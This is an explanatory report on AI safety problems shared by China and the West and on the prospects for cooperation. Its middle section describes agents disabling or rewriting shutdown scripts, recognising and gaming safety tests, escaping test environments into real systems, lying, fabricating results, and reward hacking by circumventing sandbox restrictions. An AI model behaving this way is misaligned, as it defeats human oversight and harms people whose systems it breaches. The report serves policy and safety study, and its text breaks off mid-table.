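# AI safety and governance problems that China and the West share, and the cooperation they make possible

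## The actors, and what it means to share a problem

The United States and China account for most of the world's advanced AI development, and their companies and governments compete for the lead in it. Both countries also face many of the same problems. Models behave differently when they recognise a test, companies disclose little about the risks they find, and nobody can recall a model once its files are free to download. Government agencies in both countries often lack the experts or the legal authority to test a model before its public release. Some officials and researchers think these shared problems allow selective cooperation, in which the two countries work together on a few issues while competing on the rest. Others expect rivalry, distrust or differing aims to prevent it.

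Both attitudes can exist in one company. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to protect its lead, yet both have called for cooperation with China on safety. President Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, but in September 2026 his government and China's agreed on a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

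### American, Chinese and European actors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead American work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. In China, by contrast, dozens of companies have competitive models, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Some are technology giants, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. This spread makes an agreement among developers harder, because three companies would cover most of the American frontier, while covering as much of China's would take more.

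American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can reach them only through servers the companies control. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

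Chinese models trail the American frontier by some months, though estimates vary with who is measuring and what they measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Open-weight models as a group, whatever their country, are somewhat closer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, but six to seven months for cyber abilities in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. American officials therefore have only a short lead to guard. Within a year or so, a downloadable Chinese model will probably be able to do whatever a closed American model can do today.

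The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of public AI services. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, a company must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before the model can legally launch. A committee known as TC260 writes most of China's AI security standards. Several institutions do the testing, including the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, a think-tank under the industry ministry. In February 2025 these bodies and others formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Later that year the association had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary by outside specialists.

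Policy in Washington has been less steady. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) traces the shift from President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI to President Trump's January 2025 order, which revoked it and made American dominance the goal. CAISI works closely with Britain's AI Security Institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The European Union has fewer leading developers, but its AI Act of 2024 binds any company that offers models there, including American and Chinese ones. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

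### The argument for cooperation

Set out in steps, the case for cooperating on a common problem looks like this:

1. Both sides have the same problem.
2. Each side gains if the other handles it better.
3. Each side can help the other without handing over an advantage.
4. Cooperation on that problem is therefore feasible.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War example that fits every step. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries had warheads that somebody might set off without orders. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

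However, cooperation can fail even when all the argument's premises are true. Suppose the United States and China would both be better off if neither rushed models to market, but each might be better off still if only the other held back. Cooperation can then fail because neither side believes the other's promise. The American engineers needed no Soviet promise in return for their lock designs, which is partly why that case went so smoothly.

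### Parallel problems, cross-border risks and rivalry-driven problems

How much the gap matters depends on what kind of problem the two sides have in common.

A parallel problem is one that each country has at home and can solve without the other, such as drunk driving. Stopping drunk drivers in France does not make Brazilian roads safer, but Brazil can copy the French laws that worked. A chatbot that draws a lonely teenager into an unhealthy attachment is also a parallel problem when it happens separately in Ohio and in Sichuan. Countries can cooperate on such problems by learning from each other, which requires little trust and often no negotiation. For instance, the Shanghai AI Lab has run risk tests with Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers. But officials have little motive to spend political capital on this cooperation, because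 neither government gains much when the other's teenagers are safer.

A cross-border risk is one where a failure in one country can harm the other. If a factory spills poison into a river, towns downstream in another country suffer, and their own environmental laws cannot protect them. Similarly, a criminal could use a Chinese model to break into an American hospital's computers, or an American model to break into a Chinese hospital's. The country that suffers the harm may already follow good practice, so copying it from the other is not enough. The two sides have to act together, by warning each other, tracing the culprit or agreeing on minimum precautions. Bucknall and colleagues point to US–Chinese agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency as an example of such cooperation.

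A rivalry-driven problem is one that each side makes worse for the other by competing. Two shops on one street, for example, may each open on Sundays only because the other does, though both owners would rather have the day off. Pressure to release a model before its tests are finished works the same way between AI companies, and between governments that fear falling behind. Advice does not help, because the shopkeepers already know how to close. They need mutual restraint, with each holding back on condition that the other does. Biden and Xi Jinping made a bargain of this form in November 2024, when they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

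One topic can involve more than one kind of shared problem. Poor testing before release is a parallel problem while a model stays in its home market. It becomes a cross-border risk once the model's weights are on the internet. If the developer skipped the tests to beat a competitor, rivalry is also part of the cause. Calling something "a shared problem" therefore does very little to determine what the two governments should do.

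### Four questions for each case

The premises and the gap between them translate into four questions to put to any proposed area of cooperation:

- Do both sides have the problem?
- Does one side's failure harm the other?
- Can one side help without strengthening a rival?
- Can each side check the other's promises?

Asking about harm mostly separates parallel problems from the rest, and so indicates how strong a motive each government has. It is harder to judge whether help strengthens a rival, because safety research and ordinary AI research overlap. Bucknall and colleagues list four ways cooperation on safety can go wrong for a country. It may advance dangerous abilities everywhere. It may help the rival catch up. It may expose secrets about another strategic technology, as when a joint study of AI-assisted cyberattacks requires details of the power grid the attacks would hit. A partner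 may also use its access to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

Some safety methods also make models more useful. Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, partly for safety, but it improved usefulness as well. An American official who worries about the few months' lead therefore has reason to ask whether joint work would make a Chinese partner's models safer or more useful. There is less reason to worry about work that only records what everyone already knows, such as a common definition of an AI incident.

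Checking whether promises are kept matters a great deal for a rivalry-driven problem but little for a parallel one. Checking also carries risks, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, dealt with this by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Each side therefore knew in advance how much the other would see. Researchers have proposed comparable methods for AI, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described hardware-based versions as still at an early stage.

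### Agreement in words: Bletchley and "anquan"

It seems easy to show that both sides have the problem, since China and Western governments endorsed a common list of AI dangers at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom. The signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances".

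The declaration set no tests or deadlines. A smaller group addressed testing on 2 November, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, the EU and nine other governments as participants, but not China. Camp and Bachman read Bletchley as an early sign that China was willing to engage on AI safety, which seems fair. China showed that it was willing to talk, but the declaration left each government free to decide what safety meant at home.

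The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in protection from accidents, and "security", as in protection from enemies, which includes the security of the state. When a Chinese official speaks of *rengong zhineng anquan*, an English translator has to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security" or use both. The official may be talking about preventing a model from escaping its operators' control, or about preventing it from answering questions about Taiwan in a way the Communist Party forbids.

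The China Media Project used this in 2025 to argue that Western researchers who hear "safety" and assume a common purpose are mistaken about what Chinese law first requires of a developer. Its researcher Alex Colville examined a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to guard against 31 main risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three approved chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's efforts instead. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international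 ones and that dialogue on catastrophic risks is right.

The evidence for that is good, but it does not show that the Chinese side ignores the technical risks. TC260's 2024 security requirements contain the political list, and in the same document the committee told service providers to be careful with models that can deceive humans or copy or modify themselves.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for such overlaps more systematically. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed. They judged agreement strong on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how a system works. They judged it moderate on bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and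 the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, and weak on privacy. The two sides agreed less on remedies. Both wanted models tested, for example, but they differed on what to test for, and they had little in common on liability or on what companies should disclose.

The American half of this comparison is dated. Of its 189 passages, 161 come from executive-branch documents, and a leading source was the Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also settled doubtful cases by discussion and did not formally measure how often two readers agreed. The study is decent evidence that people in both systems had named the same technical faults by 2024, but weaker evidence of what either government wants now.

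*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements by senior scientists, company leaders and officials about the most extreme risks. Experts in both countries feared loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of self-improvement by AI, would end in catastrophe by default. Fang Binxing, a Chinese network-security specialist, warned of systems that would harm people to protect themselves. In the US Senate, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave similar warnings. The clearest difference was the Chinese concern with speech that breaches socialist values.

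Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common fear of those risks is in either country. They attribute talk of existential risk in China to an influential minority of scholars. But some of these scholars advise the government, which may be enough for a first conversation.

This reply leaves two practical difficulties. First, the same risk can lead to different tests. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography. A tester using that category checks whether a model prints forbidden text. The Biden order focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be weapon-maker could already do with the internet, and measuring that takes different experts and a different experiment. Second, the same tools can serve different purposes.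 Filtering training data and rehearsing hostile questions can teach a model to refuse questions about Taiwan as effectively as requests for a nerve gas recipe. A Western laboratory that shares these methods has to accept that it may be improving censorship as well as safety.

Unofficial talks have made some progress toward a shared vocabulary. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held such talks on AI and national security since about 2019, and they publish a joint glossary of AI terms. Camp and Bachman count the glossary among the most useful results of the unofficial meetings.

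## Models that recognise tests or act against instructions

Chinese and Western experts had named loss of control as a danger by 2024, but it is hard to measure. Researchers usually test for it with a safety evaluation, which places a model in an invented situation and records what it does. Many of these tests now involve agents, programs that use an AI model and ordinary computer tools to complete long tasks with little supervision. A tester might give an agent some files to process, warn it that a shutdown is coming, and count how often it disables the shutdown program to finish the job. But an agent that can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave worse in real use than it did in the test.

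### How a good test result can hide a bad model

Suppose an agent disables the shutdown program in 1% of runs when it recognises a test, and in 20% when it does not. An older version of the agent recognises half of its tests, and a newer version recognises 90%. In 1,000 runs, the failures would look like this:

| | Runs recognised as tests | Runs not recognised | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
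| Older version, under test | 500 (5 failures) | 500 (100 failures) | 105 |
| Newer version, under test | 900 (9 failures) | 100 (20 failures) | 29 |
| Either version, in real use | 0 | 1,000 (200 failures) | 200 |

Both versions fail 20% of the time in real use. In tests, the newer version fails only 2.9% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the older one, because it is better at recognising tests. This makes it look more than three times as safe.

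In practice, testers do not know the two underlying rates. Awareness can also raise the measured failure rate, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may disable a shutdown program that it would leave alone in a real office. A tester who finds a lot of awareness therefore cannot simply adjust the failure rate upwards, and has to treat the result as uncertain.

### Evaluation awareness on both sides

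In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published a study of whether models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai recognise that they are being tested. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, used a test developed by Anthropic, in which a fictional scenario threatens a model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow 2026) reports that test awareness in the Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to close to American levels. The laboratory attributed the rise to a broader jump in ability.

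The figures vary a lot between companies. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. "Close to American levels" fairly describes Kimi, but DeepSeek's model had less than a quarter of Claude's score. Some of the evidence comes from what models write while they reason, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. A model could also recognise a test without writing that it had, so a count of written remarks may be too low.

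On another kind of task, a Chinese model referred to the test set-up more often than an American one. The biology-software company LatchBio read through 2,544 runs of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on the company's own tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports such references in about 61% of runs, against 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 often tried to work out what a "grader" wanted, even where no grader existed. LatchBio's measure differs a little from Neo Research's, since a model can reason about its marks without suspecting a safety test. Still, the two results are good evidence that Chinese and American developers both already face the problem of test awareness.

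### Shutdown tests on Chinese models

Two Chinese groups published tests of DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2026, and both ran into this difficulty. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2% of tests. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

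The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its work, and that a plain instruction may remove much of the problem. The Fangcun researchers similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". But the model often appeared to recognise the evaluation, and a sentence about allowing shutdown may have made the test easier to spot.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests for AI risks, examined a larger DeepSeek model in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, the extra filters that a company can put around a model, and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these filters. Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to replicate, improve itself or act covertly for long,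 so it would probably have little success in resisting shutdown. Concordia also reported that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, and advised care in reading the results. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings.

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the restrictions placed on them. In one, described in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models competed for a simulated business contract. They lied about their capabilities, and lied more boldly when told to try again. In another case, agents that had failed at a task made up results and files to hide it. Most of these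 were controlled experiments, and researchers had designed many of them to provoke failure. They show that the behaviour is possible, but provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Concordia's risk monitoring

Concordia also compares 15 leading developers over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers American models including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Google's models, and Chinese models including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and MiniMax. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the method and first results.

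Each model gets a capability score and a safety score in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Capability tests measure, for example, whether a model can exploit a software flaw or correct a laboratory procedure. Safety tests measure, for example, whether it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it past its safeguards, and tells the truth. A risk index combines the scores, so a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards ranks highest.

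The first report, in November 2025, found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four domains, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. This measure tracks the record, so it can never fall, and one risky release raises it even if every other developer behaves better.

Risk showed no clear pattern by country. It stayed low for GPT and Claude in every domain. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, it peaked early in the three misuse domains and then fell. The sharp rise in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, an American model, and the steep rise in biological risk came from Hunyuan, a Chinese one. Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than others but roughly as safe, so their risk was higher.

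Two later reports suggest that safety has been harder to improve on loss of control than on misuse. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One possible reason is that developers have years of practice at training models to refuse requests, but much less at making agents behave well through long tasks. In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. But Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July. New tests or a new scale can change an index even when the models stay the same, so the August rise may not be directly comparable with the 50% of the year before.

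Another weakness of Concordia's loss-of-control index is that it uses honesty as an early warning, and honesty in a short test only indirectly measures what an agent will do with a company's computers. Including honesty is still reasonable, because people cannot easily supervise a model that misstates its abilities or actions. In the first report, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. If newer models recognise more of the tests, their safety scores could improve or stagnate while their behaviour in use gets worse.

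### Escapes from American tests

In 2026 the American companies also had failures outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. AsiaOne also reports that in September Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which a Claude model entered real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models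 discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The models mistook the real world for a test and did things that would have been harmless in a simulation. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model will recognise a test. A model that has met thousands of artificial settings in training may come to treat any odd situation as another one. More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they may do little to stop it from mistaking real situations for tests.

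Other American companies have had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its own models had done the same, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### The lack of Chinese disclosures

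No Chinese developer has disclosed a comparable escape. Reuters, which also interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry, found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had independently reached the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

One of several possible explanations is that Chinese agents may not yet be capable enough. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need further advances before they encountered such cases. CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. Chinese models should match the American agents of July 2026 by early 2027 or so, and continued silence after that would need another explanation.

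Incidents may also have gone unreported. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think-tank, told Reuters that "incidents might not be publicly reported". Chinese companies face less public scrutiny than American ones, and fewer of their employees speak out. Companies might also have missed incidents. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community in China and are looking for funding and partners, so they have some reason to describe a shortage, but they also teach employees of these companies.

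Outsiders have seen more of what happens inside American companies than inside Chinese ones. The American non-profit METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing. Concordia and Fangcun tested DeepSeek's models only through the interface that customers use, so their tests would not reveal an escape during training.

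The silence is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers have had no incidents. It is somewhat better evidence that no Chinese agent has caused serious damage abroad, because a foreign victim would have had reason to speak up, as Australia did, though a victim may not be able to tell which model was behind an attack.

Chinese officials treat the danger as China's concern too. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director of a CAC bureau, said that models escaping their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", without saying whose models she meant. This was stronger language than before. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think-tank had earlier accepted the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The state-backed tester CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark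 in February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

### What developers do about models that cheat

Developers have more direct control over one likely source of this behaviour. They train agents by setting tasks and rewarding success, which is usually checked automatically. An agent can then earn the reward in a way its developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to write a program that sorts any list might write one that passes the test by printing the answers to the lists in it, but cannot sort any others. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) attributes reward hacking to measures that only partly capture what people want, and finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

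Cheating matters for loss of control because it can lead to other misbehaviour. In experiments on a version of Claude, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage code and pretend to obey, though nobody had trained them to do either.

Chinese and Western models both have this problem, at rates that depend heavily on the model and the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for a Claude model to 13.9%. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the American testing company Gray Swan recorded cheating on ordinary tasks in 8.0% of runs by Google's new Gemini 4 Neon.

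Anthropic has reported on cheating for several years in its model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a researcher's digest of 13 of these cards, covers how the company detects, measures and reduces cheating. One method is to set programming problems that have no honest solution, so any model that passes must have cheated. Another, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. In the Claude experiments, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, apparently because it no longer learned that it was a system that breaks rules.

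DeepSeek's own account, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, September 2026), describes the system on which the company trains its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated practice computer that should keep its mistakes from doing harm outside. One production unit of the system runs about three million sandboxes a day, so staff cannot watch each one.

Some of DeepSeek's agents went outside their task and searched the platform's files for leftover answers, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. After DeepSeek restricted access, some agents found a technical way round the restriction, which could damage the shared system. DeepSeek concluded that no single mechanism would prevent all misbehaviour. It now monitors agents more closely to catch new tricks, tightens access as the models change, and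 tries to avoid rewarding deception. Fan (2026), in *DeepSeek最新智能体论文*, adds that ordinary mistakes by agents can also bring down parts of the system, so damage alone does not show that an agent was cheating.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), another Chinese developer's report on an agent model, describes a similar approach in more detail, with precautions for each stage of training. Before a task begins, the developer removes old solutions from the files and separates the task from others. While the agent works, the system blocks known ways of cheating and tells the agent it has done so, which lets the work continue. Afterwards, the developer audits the record and excludes confirmed cheating from training. This exclusion matters most for the model's habits, because an agent rewarded for cheating will learn to cheat more.

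These published methods have much in common with American practice, but it is less clear how widely Chinese companies use them. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the practice tasks released by the Chinese company Xiaomi with a 2026 model leaked information in their files' change history. They also report, from conversations with employees, that project leaders would rather put senior researchers on capabilities and that companies consider delay too damaging. American companies face the same temptation, so rivalry causes part of the problem.

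### Prospects for cooperation on loss of control

Chinese and American models have both clearly shown this problem in tests, and American models have also shown it in real incidents. Researchers in both countries agree on the basic aim. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, lists interruptibility, the ability to stop a system, among its principles.

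One side's failure can harm the other. An agent that reaches the internet can enter a computer in any country, as the breach in Australia showed. A model's faults can also spread to software built on it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, an online platform for developers, in the week after its October release, so other people's software was already using it when Fangcun published its results. Cheating that a developer catches and corrects during training is closer to a parallel problem, which each side faces separately, unless the agent escapes the developer's systems first.

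Tests are fairly safe to share with a rival, though other kinds of help may strengthen it more. Neo Research used Anthropic's test on Chinese models without any agreement between governments, and Anthropic (2026) included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 when it simulated misbehaving agents from six developers. But tests become less useful as they spread, because they may end up in models' training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason.

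*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, an auditing non-profit, tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. A Chinese auditor might one day test an American model this way, or the reverse. However, the pilot still required trusting Google at some points, which a rival government would be less willing to do.

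Helping to stop agents from cheating is more sensitive, because an agent that really solves its tasks is a better product. CMLKevin and Sun invite Western researchers to join their plan to find and repair faulty training tasks at Chinese companies. If the plan worked, Chinese models would probably become safer and more capable, so American officials could reasonably object. But DeepSeek and Anthropic have already published a good deal about how their agents cheat, so exchanging those findings would give away little that is new.

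The weakest point is checking whether promises are kept. Western researchers can freely test many Chinese models, while Chinese researchers find it harder to test closed American ones, although Concordia included OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol in its comparison. Neither side can examine the other's unreleased models, and the July escape came from a developer's own test environment. Evaluation awareness makes checking even harder, because a company could truthfully report that its model passed every test and still be wrong about how it behaves in use.

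A promise to keep all agents contained would therefore be hard to verify. Warnings about incidents, which the two governments' new channel could carry, require much less trust. If one country warns the other that an agent has escaped, the engineers who receive the warning can search for the agent themselves rather than take the sender's word for it.

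## What companies promise and disclose about safety

Outsiders cannot examine an AI company's unreleased models, so they depend heavily on what the company promises and publishes. Developers in China and the West have made similar promises to test their models and report the results. The leading American companies publish far more than the Chinese ones, but several have weakened their boldest promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

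### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and France's Mistral, along with three Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would judge and limit severe risks.

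In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, coordinated the effort. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, none of which had signed in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a surprising consensus among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards.

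| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Test models for safety before release |
| Limits | Define how much risk would be intolerable | No defined limits |
| If a model exceeds the limits | Do not develop or release it unless safeguards bring the risk down | No equivalent |
| Organisation | Assign responsibility and resources within the company | Set up a safety team and a system for managing risk |
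| Security | Protect unreleased weights from theft | Protect data, software and hardware |
| Disclosure | Publish the framework and report on its use, apart from sensitive details | Disclose safety practices and make models more transparent |

The main difference is the stopping rule. Unless a company defines an intolerable risk in advance, outsiders have no limit to hold it to and can't easily tell whether it broke its word by releasing a risky model.

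Chinese companies renewed their commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. A commentary in AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled those commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was uneven. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the index, Z.ai still had no published safety framework in July 2026, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

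### Published safety results

Outsiders cannot see whether a company has tested a model in private, but they can look for published results. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, did this for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the findings:

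- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model.
- Nine of those (1.1% of the total) had the result at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 releases with some disclosure but no result for the model being released. The figure for results at launch matters most to someone deciding whether to use a new model. DeepSeek, for example, launched its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety tests in the supplement to a *Nature* paper that September, after people had been using R1 for eight months.

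It is easy to read too much into the 3.6% figure, because it depends on what counts as a release. If a company offers one model in ten sizes and publishes safety tests of only the largest, its disclosure rate is 10% when each size counts as a release and 100% when the whole family counts as one. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many of the 857 releases must be small variants or minor updates. The count also goes back to 2021, before safety reports were common anywhere.

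Concordia counted companies instead, and found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the previous year, according to a commentary in Jewish World Review. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's percentage, because a company that reports results for one flagship model and none for forty variants is included in Concordia's count but barely raises the percentage. However, small variants can't explain why the other five developers reported no safety results with any release.

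Neither count shows how far China is behind the West, because there is no matching count of Western releases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish a report with each flagship model, so they would do much better in a count of flagships. Western companies might do less well in a count that included every small model and update from Google and Meta.

Chinese practice also changed in the autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests of frontier risks. Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to do so, according to *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column (Thorbecke, 2026). DeepSeek paid for Concordia's tests of V4 Pro at about the same time. Outsiders can learn a good deal about two widely used models from these detailed reports, although two reports would barely change a percentage based on 857 releases.

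### Grades for nine companies

The AI Safety Index comes closer to a direct comparison because it uses the same indicators for Chinese and Western companies. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven independent experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged their grades. The experts judged companies against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas.

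| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | B- |
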